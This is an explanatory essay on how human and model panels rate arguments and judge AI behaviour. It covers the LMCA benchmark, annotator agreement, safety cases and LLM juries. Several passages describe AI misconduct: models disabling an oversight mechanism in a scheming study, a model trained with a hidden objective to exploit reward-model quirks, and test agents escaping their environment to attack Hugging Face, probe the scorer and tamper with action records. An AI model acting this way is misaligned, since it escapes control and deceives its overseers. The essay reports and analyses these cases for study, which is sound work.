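According to two of the critiques, the premises contain a hidden moral claim. The first places it in the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes. This is a mistake, because a person can report a belief without sharing it. The second places it in the premise that all her beliefs are true, since anyone who accepts that premise has also accepted her moral opinions. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques reach the same conclusion, so the difference in scores reflects their reasoning.

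The second critique refutes this derivation, but somebody might still find a better one. A perfect score therefore means that an argument failed, though its conclusion may still be true. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments well will help people reach better conclusions, because people usually reach conclusions on such topics by weighing arguments. Their rating test does not check this assumption.

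### Seven ratings and one measure of disagreement

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, scored the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument like this:

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Mistaken critique | Sound critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 |
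| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

A long rubric defines the ratings. If centrality multiplied by strength is 0.25, somebody who found the position compelling should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength, so a critique of dualism that only reports what most philosophers think scores 0. A critique that refutes only one of a position's two equally plausible readings gets a very low score.

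Another team could reasonably have given partial credit in that last case. So some of the raters' agreement comes from conventions they adopted, as it did on the British panels that worked out their own rules for grading impact. But these conventions are in writing, so a second group could apply them without meeting the first.

Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong point about something minor or a weak point about something central. In one case, the position was that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, should be used partly because it spares them from voting strategically. The critique was that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third does better to vote only for her favourite if she is sure the third will lose. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it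 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters chose 0.35 overall. They agreed on how much the critique damaged the position even though they scored its centrality and strength differently. This is a reason not to take separate votes on parts that judges cannot clearly separate.

To measure disagreement, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, which they call a loss:

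loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the gap on that item. The weights add up to 1, so two people whose ratings differ by 0.1 on every item have a loss of 0.1. If the reference rating for clarity is below 0.5, only the gaps in clarity and overall count, each with a weight of one half, because the other scores for an unintelligible critique mean little.

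The language model Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument highly, giving it 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. Its loss against Emery Cooper's ratings is 0.73 (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10), compared with 0.045 for Chi Nguyen, the human rater who thought slightly better of the critique than Cooper did.

### The rating test

For the test, the team randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings beforehand. Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test, and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The others usually knew, and rated the critiques at about the same time as one another.

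The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and spent some more time doing so in writing. The meetings allowed eight or nine minutes per critique, about as long as one person needs to rate a short critique alone. Their instructions were to change a rating only for reasons that concerned the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed.

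This rule addresses the weakness of the interview-coding project, in which a student may have given way to her professor. Raters must ignore the mere fact that a competent colleague disagrees, even though it is evidence that they may have made a mistake. But the average of the ratings already includes that colleague's opinion, so it would count twice if everyone also moved towards it. Nobody can verify that raters followed the rule, however. A rater may find one colleague's reasons unconvincing partly because she knows that three others share her view, as apparently happened among the students choosing between job applicants.

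Cooper and colleagues compared each rater's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings. The ranges run from the rater closest to that average to the rater furthest from it.

| Ratings compared with the final average | Loss, whole test set |
|---|---|
| Each rater's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Each rater's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after rechecking alone | 0.077 |
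| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 0.169 |

After the discussion, every rater was closer to the average than any rater had been before it. The margins of error are up to 0.028 for the first ratings and 0.012 for the final ones. On the smaller set of critiques that all six people rated, their distances from the average ranged from 0.064 to 0.149 in the first ratings, with margins of up to 0.073, and from 0.044 to 0.065 in the final ones.

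### What the raters disagreed about

Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some were more substantive, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Large differences in correctness ratings were usually due to someone misjudging by eye what proportion of the statements were true, and the raters resolved these easily.

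Discussion works well for correcting misreadings, because one person can point to a sentence that another overlooked. It helps less when the text is ambiguous. Across the dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve. Sometimes a vague critique hints at a good objection, and raters have to decide whether the critique made the objection or they supplied it themselves. The team noticed this most with critiques by language models, which occasionally contain a correct point followed by a misunderstanding of it.

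Raters may also assume different background knowledge. One position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The deaf child would otherwise never have existed, so the choice has arguably harmed nobody. Many people find this intuitive, and the critique seems fairly strong at first. But philosophers have published well-known objections to person-affecting views, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against these objections, but did not always agree on how much weight to give each. A longer position text that dealt with the objections would have prevented this disagreement, with or without discussion.

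By the end of the test, the raters had reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two people. This threshold is generous, because two raters could give a critique 0.35 and 0.65, and so disagree about whether it poses a serious problem for the position, without exceeding it. The team reports that raters occasionally found no concrete reason for smaller gaps in the middle of the scale, but could usually explain the difference between ratings of 0.01 and 0.1.

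The three disagreements that stayed large each had a different cause. In one, raters continued to find each other's readings of the text implausible.

Another critique was of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth. According to the critique, both live under the same constraint, so it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison is, and neither side had anything further to support its view.

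The last large disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree on how far this objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone who made such a proposal would already know of the objection and have accepted that drawback.

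The best support for rating arguments comes from a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected, but whose strength they came to agree on closely. Differences of interpretation caused much more of the disagreement in the dataset than opposed views about conclusions did, though the team acknowledges that the result might have been different with other raters.

### How much of the gain needed a group

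Before discussing the arguments or seeing anyone else's ratings, Emery Cooper reviewed the vast majority of her own ratings in the test set. Her loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, slightly lower than any rater's initial loss. If her final loss was within the reported range of 0.058 to 0.069, this review accounted for about 70 to 85 per cent of the total fall in her loss.

The meetings therefore accounted for only a small part of her movement, and a private second look may achieve much of what discussion does with less effort. Three things complicate this conclusion. She did not recheck entirely alone, because she could consult the verdicts of the best language models, although she felt that they had helped little compared with simply looking again. Some of her first ratings also followed an older rubric, and she may have gained from updating them in a way that her colleagues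 could not. Finally, she brought her rechecked ratings to the meetings. If she defended them well and the others moved towards her, the discussion brought the final average closer to her ratings, and the comparison gives her solitary work too much credit.

Only one rater rechecked their scores, so the test cannot show how rechecking would have affected the other five. A test with a control group could show this. Half the raters would spend seven or eight hours reviewing their scores alone while the other half met, and both sets of scores would be compared with ratings from people who had done neither.

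### From agreement to reliability

Cooper and colleagues compare everyone's final ratings with an average that includes those same ratings. When people move towards one another, whether for good or bad reasons, their distance from that average tends to shrink. Suppose four raters give a critique 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each then moves halfway to the group's average of 0.5. Their average distance from it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the critique deserved 0.9, their average error is 0.4 both before and after the discussion. The fall in the test, from 0.081–0.127 to 0.058–0.069, is proportionally no larger than the fall in this example.

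GPT-5 took no part in the discussion, so its ratings offer an outside comparison. Its loss was 0.206 against Emery Cooper's first ratings and 0.169 against the final average, so the final average was closer to GPT-5's ratings, though the margins of error overlap. But averaging several people's first ratings would also have removed some of the noise in any one person's. Isolating the effect of discussion would require comparing GPT-5 with the average of the first ratings, which the team does not report. The dataset keeps every original rating, so a researcher with access could calculate this without running a new test.

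The design also lacks a second panel like those in the grant experiments. After eight hours of discussing the same 52 critiques, another four to six raters might well have resolved the ambiguous texts in the opposite way.

The raters could also have been less alike from the start. Four of the six are among the dataset's creators, and the other two helped them. They had an interest in showing that experts can agree, and they probably shared many views about which kinds of philosophical argument are worth taking seriously. If all of them think little of person-affecting views, they will agree that critiques based on those views are weak. A panel of philosophers who hold person-affecting views could be just as unanimous that the same critiques are strong.

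Ratings not yet influenced by discussion are better evidence of reliability. In the larger dataset, the team compared three colleagues' ratings with Emery Cooper's first ratings. Oesterheld's loss was 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's was 0.151 on 103 and Kastner's was 0.159 on 127. GPT-5's loss on the same three sets was between 0.204 and 0.211. People who use this rubric therefore agree with one another more than the best model of 2025 agreed with them, and at least part of their agreement comes from something other than discussion.

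It is harder to say whether 0.15 is small. The average overall rating in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, and many critiques are so bad that any careful reader would score them near 0, which makes agreement on them easy. Agreement was harder for the American grant reviewers, because every application they judged had eventually won funding.

The test shows that a small group of like-minded experts, working from detailed written rules, can resolve most of their large disagreements about arguments, and that many of those disagreements came from misreadings or different standards. It also produced a record of where agreement stopped and why, which grant panels seldom do. It provides no evidence that the ratings made after discussion are more repeatable than the average of the private ones, or closer to the truth.

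### How the ratings are used now

The ratings now serve as an answer key for testing language models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset, renamed LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. The totals imply that more than half of the arguments have only one rating, so no second person has scored or discussed them.

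According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings of the arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that a flawless judge would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. They base this on the roughly 50 arguments that four to six people rated.

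If the noise is random, a correlation of 0.85 with flawless ratings implies that the recorded ratings have a reliability of 0.85 squared, or about 0.72. A single Australian grant assessor had a reliability of about 0.2. Much of that difference may arise because the critiques varied widely in quality. The estimate also accounts only for errors that differ between raters. If all the raters make the same mistake, a model that copies it will score higher than one that gets the answer right.

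LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. The other two parts do not involve rating arguments. One, worth 20 per cent, tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns two claims together a higher probability than one of them alone. Failing this test shows that a model is wrong somewhere, but a model that passes may still be wrong throughout. The remaining 20 per cent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory. One specialist wrote most of them and another checked the answers. A model could in principle score perfectly on both of these parts, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

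On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. After that, higher scores would mostly reflect a model's skill at predicting these particular raters.

Other researchers have begun to use the ratings as a reference. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models before and after training by how closely their ratings match a single rater's, using 747 human-written critiques from the dataset for some models and 324 for others. Its losses cannot be compared with the originally published ones because the dataset's creators have not released the full prompt they used.

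*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the ratings were also used to train a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the expert's score for a critique as a single digit. Its error was measured by how often it ranked two unseen critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert had scored far apart. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one split of the data, longer training on only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

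Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below, and to 10 per cent of equally poor human-written ones. After training, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. The gains persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not merely memorised the original phrasing, though it may still rely on other superficial cues. The results are less informative about critiques of middling quality, which the human raters also found harder to score precisely.

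The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to reason better, by rewarding arguments that the judge scores highly. They expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving their arguments. Some of those weaknesses could come from the human ratings, and the judge's test scores or further discussion among the same raters probably wouldn't reveal them.

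## Human panels that judge the behaviour of AI models

Cooper and colleagues' raters had each argument in full, but people who judge the behaviour of an AI model have only a record of what it wrote and did, and often have to decide why it acted that way. Developers and outside evaluators give this work to small groups, who label conversations, search a model for hidden faults, or decide whether the evidence supports releasing it.

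### What a transcript leaves open

Some of a panel's judgements have a settled method. An airline might use a language model as a customer-service agent that can read and change bookings. If the agent cancels a reservation, reviewers can check the database to confirm it. It is harder to judge whether the agent followed the spirit of the airline's policy. For example, the policy might forbid refunds on cheap tickets, and the agent might give a stranded passenger a voucher instead. One reviewer might think the rule is meant to prevent payouts of any kind, while another thinks it covers only cash, and the written policy doesn't settle which reading is right.

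Reviewers who want to know whether a model meant to deceive someone often read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models received hints about the answers to test questions. The hints frequently changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on them in their chain of thought in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some researchers interpreted the omissions as signs of deception. Others doubt that a chain of thought describes how the model reached its answer. If it does not, neither an omission nor an admission would establish whether the model meant to deceive.

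Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release combines a prediction with a choice about how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers can't test the prediction by putting the model where it could do serious harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far those results apply to the model under review, and competent people disagree about that.

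### Scheming and the apes that used sign language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like a new compound word, but she could have been signing "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough. The psychologist Herbert Terrace shared their hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he reviewed his videos of every exchange between Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.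 Nim's best-known long "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the funding collapsed.

Researchers who believed that apes could learn language were free to compare impressions, but this did not protect them from error. They wanted the same result, had grown fond of the animals, and had not agreed on what would count against their hypothesis. Summerfield and colleagues call the researchers' standard of success "know-it-when-you-see-it". Terrace made progress by keeping a complete record and testing a more mundane explanation, that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got a treat.

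Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in the research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism, and the researchers called this scheming. A sceptic could say that the models had done as they were told. To choose between these descriptions, a panel would need to see what the same models do without the instruction. If its members read only the most striking transcripts, they will probably all be struck by them, and their agreement will not help to decide which description is right.

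Summerfield and colleagues chose a field that they knew had gone wrong, so their comparison can't show how often shared enthusiasm misleads people. They do not rule out that AI models can scheme, and they give several reasons why models might. A panel whose members all enjoy debunking claims of scheming would have the same weakness as a panel of believers.

### One meeting about a policy

Reviewers who disagree about labels can meet to agree on criteria and then judge again. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tried this on conversations between language-model agents and simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Im and a colleague from the same company separately read 120 conversations and the relevant policy. For each conversation, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the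 customer's records or leave them alone.

The panel members gave the same answer about the request in 84 per cent of conversations, about the records in 75 per cent, and about compliance with the policy in only 65 per cent. Following a procedure they had fixed in advance, they met once to discuss the policy question. They decided to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. Each member then judged all 120 conversations again, alone.

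| Policy compliance | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Same label expected by chance, as kappa estimates it | 49% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Raw agreement rose by nine percentage points, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell slightly. Under the new criterion both annotators labelled more conversations compliant, so more of their labels would match by chance. The published statistics fit only one breakdown of the second round, in which one annotator labelled 100 conversations compliant and the other 83. Random labels in those proportions would match in 63 per cent of conversations. Agreement exceeded the level expected by chance by 16 percentage points before the meeting and by only 11 afterwards.

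Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. This estimate falls as one label becomes more common. Here it fell from 0.49 to 0.36, so AC1 nearly doubled. Im had decided before the study to report both statistics, which ruled out choosing the more favourable one afterwards. But readers who prefer kappa will conclude that the meeting achieved nothing, while those who prefer AC1 will conclude that it helped a great deal.

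Agreement got worse on violations, which are what safety reviewers mostly want to know about. The same breakdown implies that after the meeting both annotators saw a violation in 13 conversations, and only one of them did in another 31. They therefore agreed on 30 per cent of the conversations in which at least one of them saw a violation, down from at least 42 per cent before the meeting. The violations that remained under the narrower criterion may have been harder to recognise.

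The meeting also changed what the annotators were judging. Another pair might have decided that a broken rule counts even if the agent repairs the damage, and an airline might well take the same view. That pair could have reached the same level of agreement with quite different labels, but Im had no second pair to compare. The annotators were also judging conversations they had already read, which may itself have made them more consistent.

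Finally, the two annotators met and settled every remaining dispute, though they were free to leave cases undecided. Of the 31 disputed conversations, 24 ended up labelled as violations, so the stricter annotator must have won at least 17 disputes and may have won all of them. As in Campbell and colleagues' interview project, full agreement after negotiation doesn't show who was right. Im still needed a single set of labels as the standard for testing automated evaluators.

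### Calibrating raters or averaging them

Raters who meet before the main work begins can't draw on memories of the cases. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, held such a meeting to prepare three people to rate recordings of telephone conversations with an AI agent. They wanted human ratings against which to test a language model that judges audio. The raters scored five practice conversations alone, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the scoring guide. They then separately scored 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clear speech and the handling of interruptions.

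Raters of the 209 recordings agreed about as much as chance would predict, with Krippendorff's alpha between −0.15 and 0.08 depending on the quality being rated. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. They say most conversations deserved scores near the top of the scale, which left few real differences to agree about, as with the NIH applications that had all won funding.

The explanation fits some qualities much better than others. Scores for the handling of accents averaged 4.88, and the three raters were within a point of one another on 88.5 per cent of recordings. Scores for interruptions averaged only 3.20, well below the ceiling, and the raters were within a point of one another on just 17.7 per cent. For clarity of speech, they were within a point of one another on 50.7 per cent of recordings, and one rater's average was 1.11 points above another's, so the meeting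 had evidently not given them a common standard. Sayyad and colleagues cite 90.9 per cent agreement on clarity as evidence that the raters were closer than alpha suggests, but that figure compares the language model with the raters' average.

The raters agreed more closely on audio clarity when the set included recordings with deliberate faults. The researchers had added faults such as noise and dead air to 57 of the recordings. The average rank correlation between raters' clarity scores was 0.47 with these recordings included and 0.07 without them. Five practice conversations are too few to measure the meeting's effect, and no comparable raters scored the recordings without a meeting.

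In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) averaged their raters' scores instead of trying to bring the raters into agreement, and the raters never discussed anything. The team recruited 124 people online, of whom 117 passed their checks, to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Each conversation received about five sets of scores on 18 qualities. Researchers use these conversations as stand-ins for dialogue with an AI system, but both speakers were human, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging AI.

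A single rater's reliability ranged from 0.12, for how human the recommender seemed, to 0.30, for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging the ratings of about five raters increased this to between 0.41 and 0.69, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. These figures come from a model that separates strict raters from lenient ones. A simpler calculation put reliability at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. However, a measure based on how raters ordered the conversations supports the higher figures.

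Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect. Scores for satisfaction, trust, usefulness and several other qualities rose and fell together, so raters seem to have formed one general impression and scored most of the qualities to match it, much as the Marie Curie raters did. Averaging the scores makes that impression more repeatable, but it doesn't make it a better measure of a specific quality such as accuracy.

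These two studies differ too much in their tasks and statistics to show whether averaging works better than a meeting. But organisers can calculate the benefit of averaging in advance. For example, they would need about 17 raters to reach a reliability of 0.7 on how human the recommender seemed. They can't predict how many meetings would have the same effect, or whether any number would.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

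An auditing game tests whether investigators can find something that the game's designers know is there. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, by exploiting their supposed quirks. The model first learned about these quirks from invented documents, which described, for example, a scorer that gives higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting.

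Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it or what they had planted. Three teams could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This is far better evidence of validity than agreement between annotators. The teams also worked separately, so the three that found the same thing did not copy one another. Access seems to have mattered more than anything the teams did in discussion, but this is uncertain because only one team had restricted access. Even if access made no difference, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

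Marks and colleagues did not give the same task to lone auditors, so the game can't show whether teamwork helped. A team may succeed simply because several people each have a chance of finding the clue. If a lone auditor would succeed 40 per cent of the time, at least one of four auditors working separately would succeed 87 per cent of the time. A team of four would have to do better than that to show that discussion helped. A fair comparison would use two groups with the same number of people, hours and access, and let only one group discuss the task.

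The planted objective was also unusually easy to prove once found. An auditor could show her colleagues the documents about reward models in the training data, then demonstrate the behaviour by asking the model for a recipe. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents, and a team might never agree that it had found one. The game shows that groups can recognise a hidden objective when there is good evidence for it, but it did not test how they would judge an ambiguous case.

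### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them took part. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a joint report on what the agents had been trying to do, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

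According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Their evidence is that the agents worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers within hours of starting to communicate, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Many were already convinced that nobody could complete their tasks in the intended way.

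If the agents wanted answers, a developer could remove much of the temptation by keeping answers out of reach, but agents that wanted to deceive the examiner would have had a motive to continue even with the answers in hand. The two accounts overlap, because OpenAI also describes attempts to tamper with records of the agents' actions. Both reports say these attempts were aimed at automated graders, with little or no sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

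Wijk and colleagues' evidence suggests that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested instead that training agents to collaborate had made them treat requests from other agents as instructions, but testing this was outside the scope of the investigation. The incident weakens one objection that Summerfield and colleagues raised in 2025, because nobody had told these agents to reach their goal at all costs and the task instructions ruled out the shortcuts they were looking for. Both accounts still rely on inferring motives from chains of thought, which is difficult.

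Researchers might separate the explanations by giving similar agents the answers, assuring them that nobody would check how they got those answers, and seeing whether they still probed the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not have run this experiment because they had no access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

Three organisations contributed to these findings but did not produce three independent judgements. METR and Redwood wrote a joint report, and in METR's copy Wijk and colleagues describe the Redwood member as contracting with METR. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the period it covered.

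Wijk and colleagues took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, used data that OpenAI supplied, and questioned nine of its researchers about the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI, in turn, acknowledges that their assessment informed its own analysis.

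The choice of data strongly affected what Wijk and colleagues could conclude. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They later received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the shared message board, and they revised their report significantly as the data improved. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was summarising, which is a particular problem in a study of motives. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and say that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

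If errors in the two accounts had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would be worth about 1.3 independent judgements. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the groups' different views of the agents' motives suggest that neither simply adopted the other's opinion. Agreement between them would have been less informative, because both worked from the same company's records.

### Confidence in a safety case

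Before releasing a model, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, and the lowest-level claims rest directly on evidence. Reviewers have to decide how confident to be in each claim and in the argument as a whole.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, worked through an argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in the hands of cybercriminals. To put probabilities on the claims at the bottom of the argument, they used a version of the Delphi method in which language models played all the experts. They proposed this to make such estimates more transparent and easier to reproduce. Their work is therefore not evidence that Delphi makes human experts more accurate on safety cases, and an estimate that the same models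 can reproduce may still be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to express confidence as a number, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case. Part of the difficulty is that small differences accumulate. Suppose a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true. A panel that gives each claim a probability of 99 per cent will have about 90 per cent confidence in the whole case, while a panel that gives each claim 95 per cent will have only about 60 per cent. The two panels would hardly notice their disagreement if they discussed one claim at a time, yet they might make opposite decisions about release.

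A panel can also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues suggest a way to decide which ones to investigate first. Looking for defeaters suits discussion better than agreeing on a probability, because members can easily demonstrate a gap, such as a test that omitted the model's most useful tools. They still have to judge how much the gap matters.

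### When the whole panel shares the mistake

Bowkis and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, argue that some of these judgements are biased as well as uncertain. They discuss plans to have AI agents do more alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of this research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people who judge the results make systematic errors, which lean in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

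One such task is deciding what an indirect test shows about a model's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely create. Another is combining pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumptions. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if the tests share an assumption that is false 5 per cent of the time, and all three fail whenever it is false, they will all miss the model in about 5 per cent of cases, or fifty times as often. A panel that overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if each test were as accurate as its designers claimed.

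Bowkis and colleagues use nineteenth-century physics as an example of experts misjudging together. Most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, although they had no direct evidence of one. They had plenty of opportunity to discuss the idea, but gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get a similar chance to correct themselves, because they could discover their mistake when a released model does serious harm.

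Discussion removes a mistake only if somebody in the room doesn't share it, or comes to doubt it, and can persuade the others. If 90 per cent of the people qualified to review a safety case accept the same false assumption, a panel of six chosen at random has a 47 per cent chance of including anyone who rejects it and an 11 per cent chance of including at least two. In laboratory studies, groups typically needed two members with the right answer to adopt it when one could not prove it to the rest. The chances are lower if the developer picks reviewers who trained together or read the same papers. If nobody objects, the members will hear one another repeat the assumption and may reasonably, but wrongly, take that as confirmation.

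Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI agents produce more of the research. Developers train these agents partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice. Agents built from the same model may also repeat one another's errors, which would make a large body of their work look like stronger evidence than it is.

Their case is an argument supported by examples. Without an answer key, it is hard to show that human judgement on a particular question is systematically wrong rather than just unreliable. Whole scientific fields have been wrong, but that history doesn't show how often this happens or whether today's safety reviewers are wrong too. Auditing games offer a partial test, since designers can plant a false assumption that most reviewers are likely to share and count how many panels question it.

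Developers could also look for reviewers with different training, who are less likely to share the assumption. Somebody is then more likely to object, but the majority will probably outvote her unless she can point to something like a failed experiment. The panel should therefore at least publish her objection alongside its verdict.

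## Panels of language models used as judges

Developers now use language models for much of the reading that human panels used to do, because a model can score thousands of transcripts cheaply. Researchers can also run the same panel of models twice, once with discussion and once without, which funders and ethics committees rarely allow with people.

### How a model scores an answer

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains the text to be judged and instructions for judging it. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes three arrangements, in which the judge rates one answer on a scale, compares it with a human-approved reference answer, or chooses the better of two answers. Comparison with a reference answer is close to a settled method. In the other two arrangements, the judge relies on what it learned about quality in training.

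*Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists biases that evaluators have found in single judges, including a preference for the model's own writing, for certain styles and for answers in a certain position. Evaluators can correct for position by showing each pair of answers in both orders, but they have no simple correction for style. In Verga and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among a group of chatbots, while human voters ranked it fourth.

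Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 each scored answers without seeing the others' scores. The researchers took the majority verdict for right-or-wrong questions and the average for ratings. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper.

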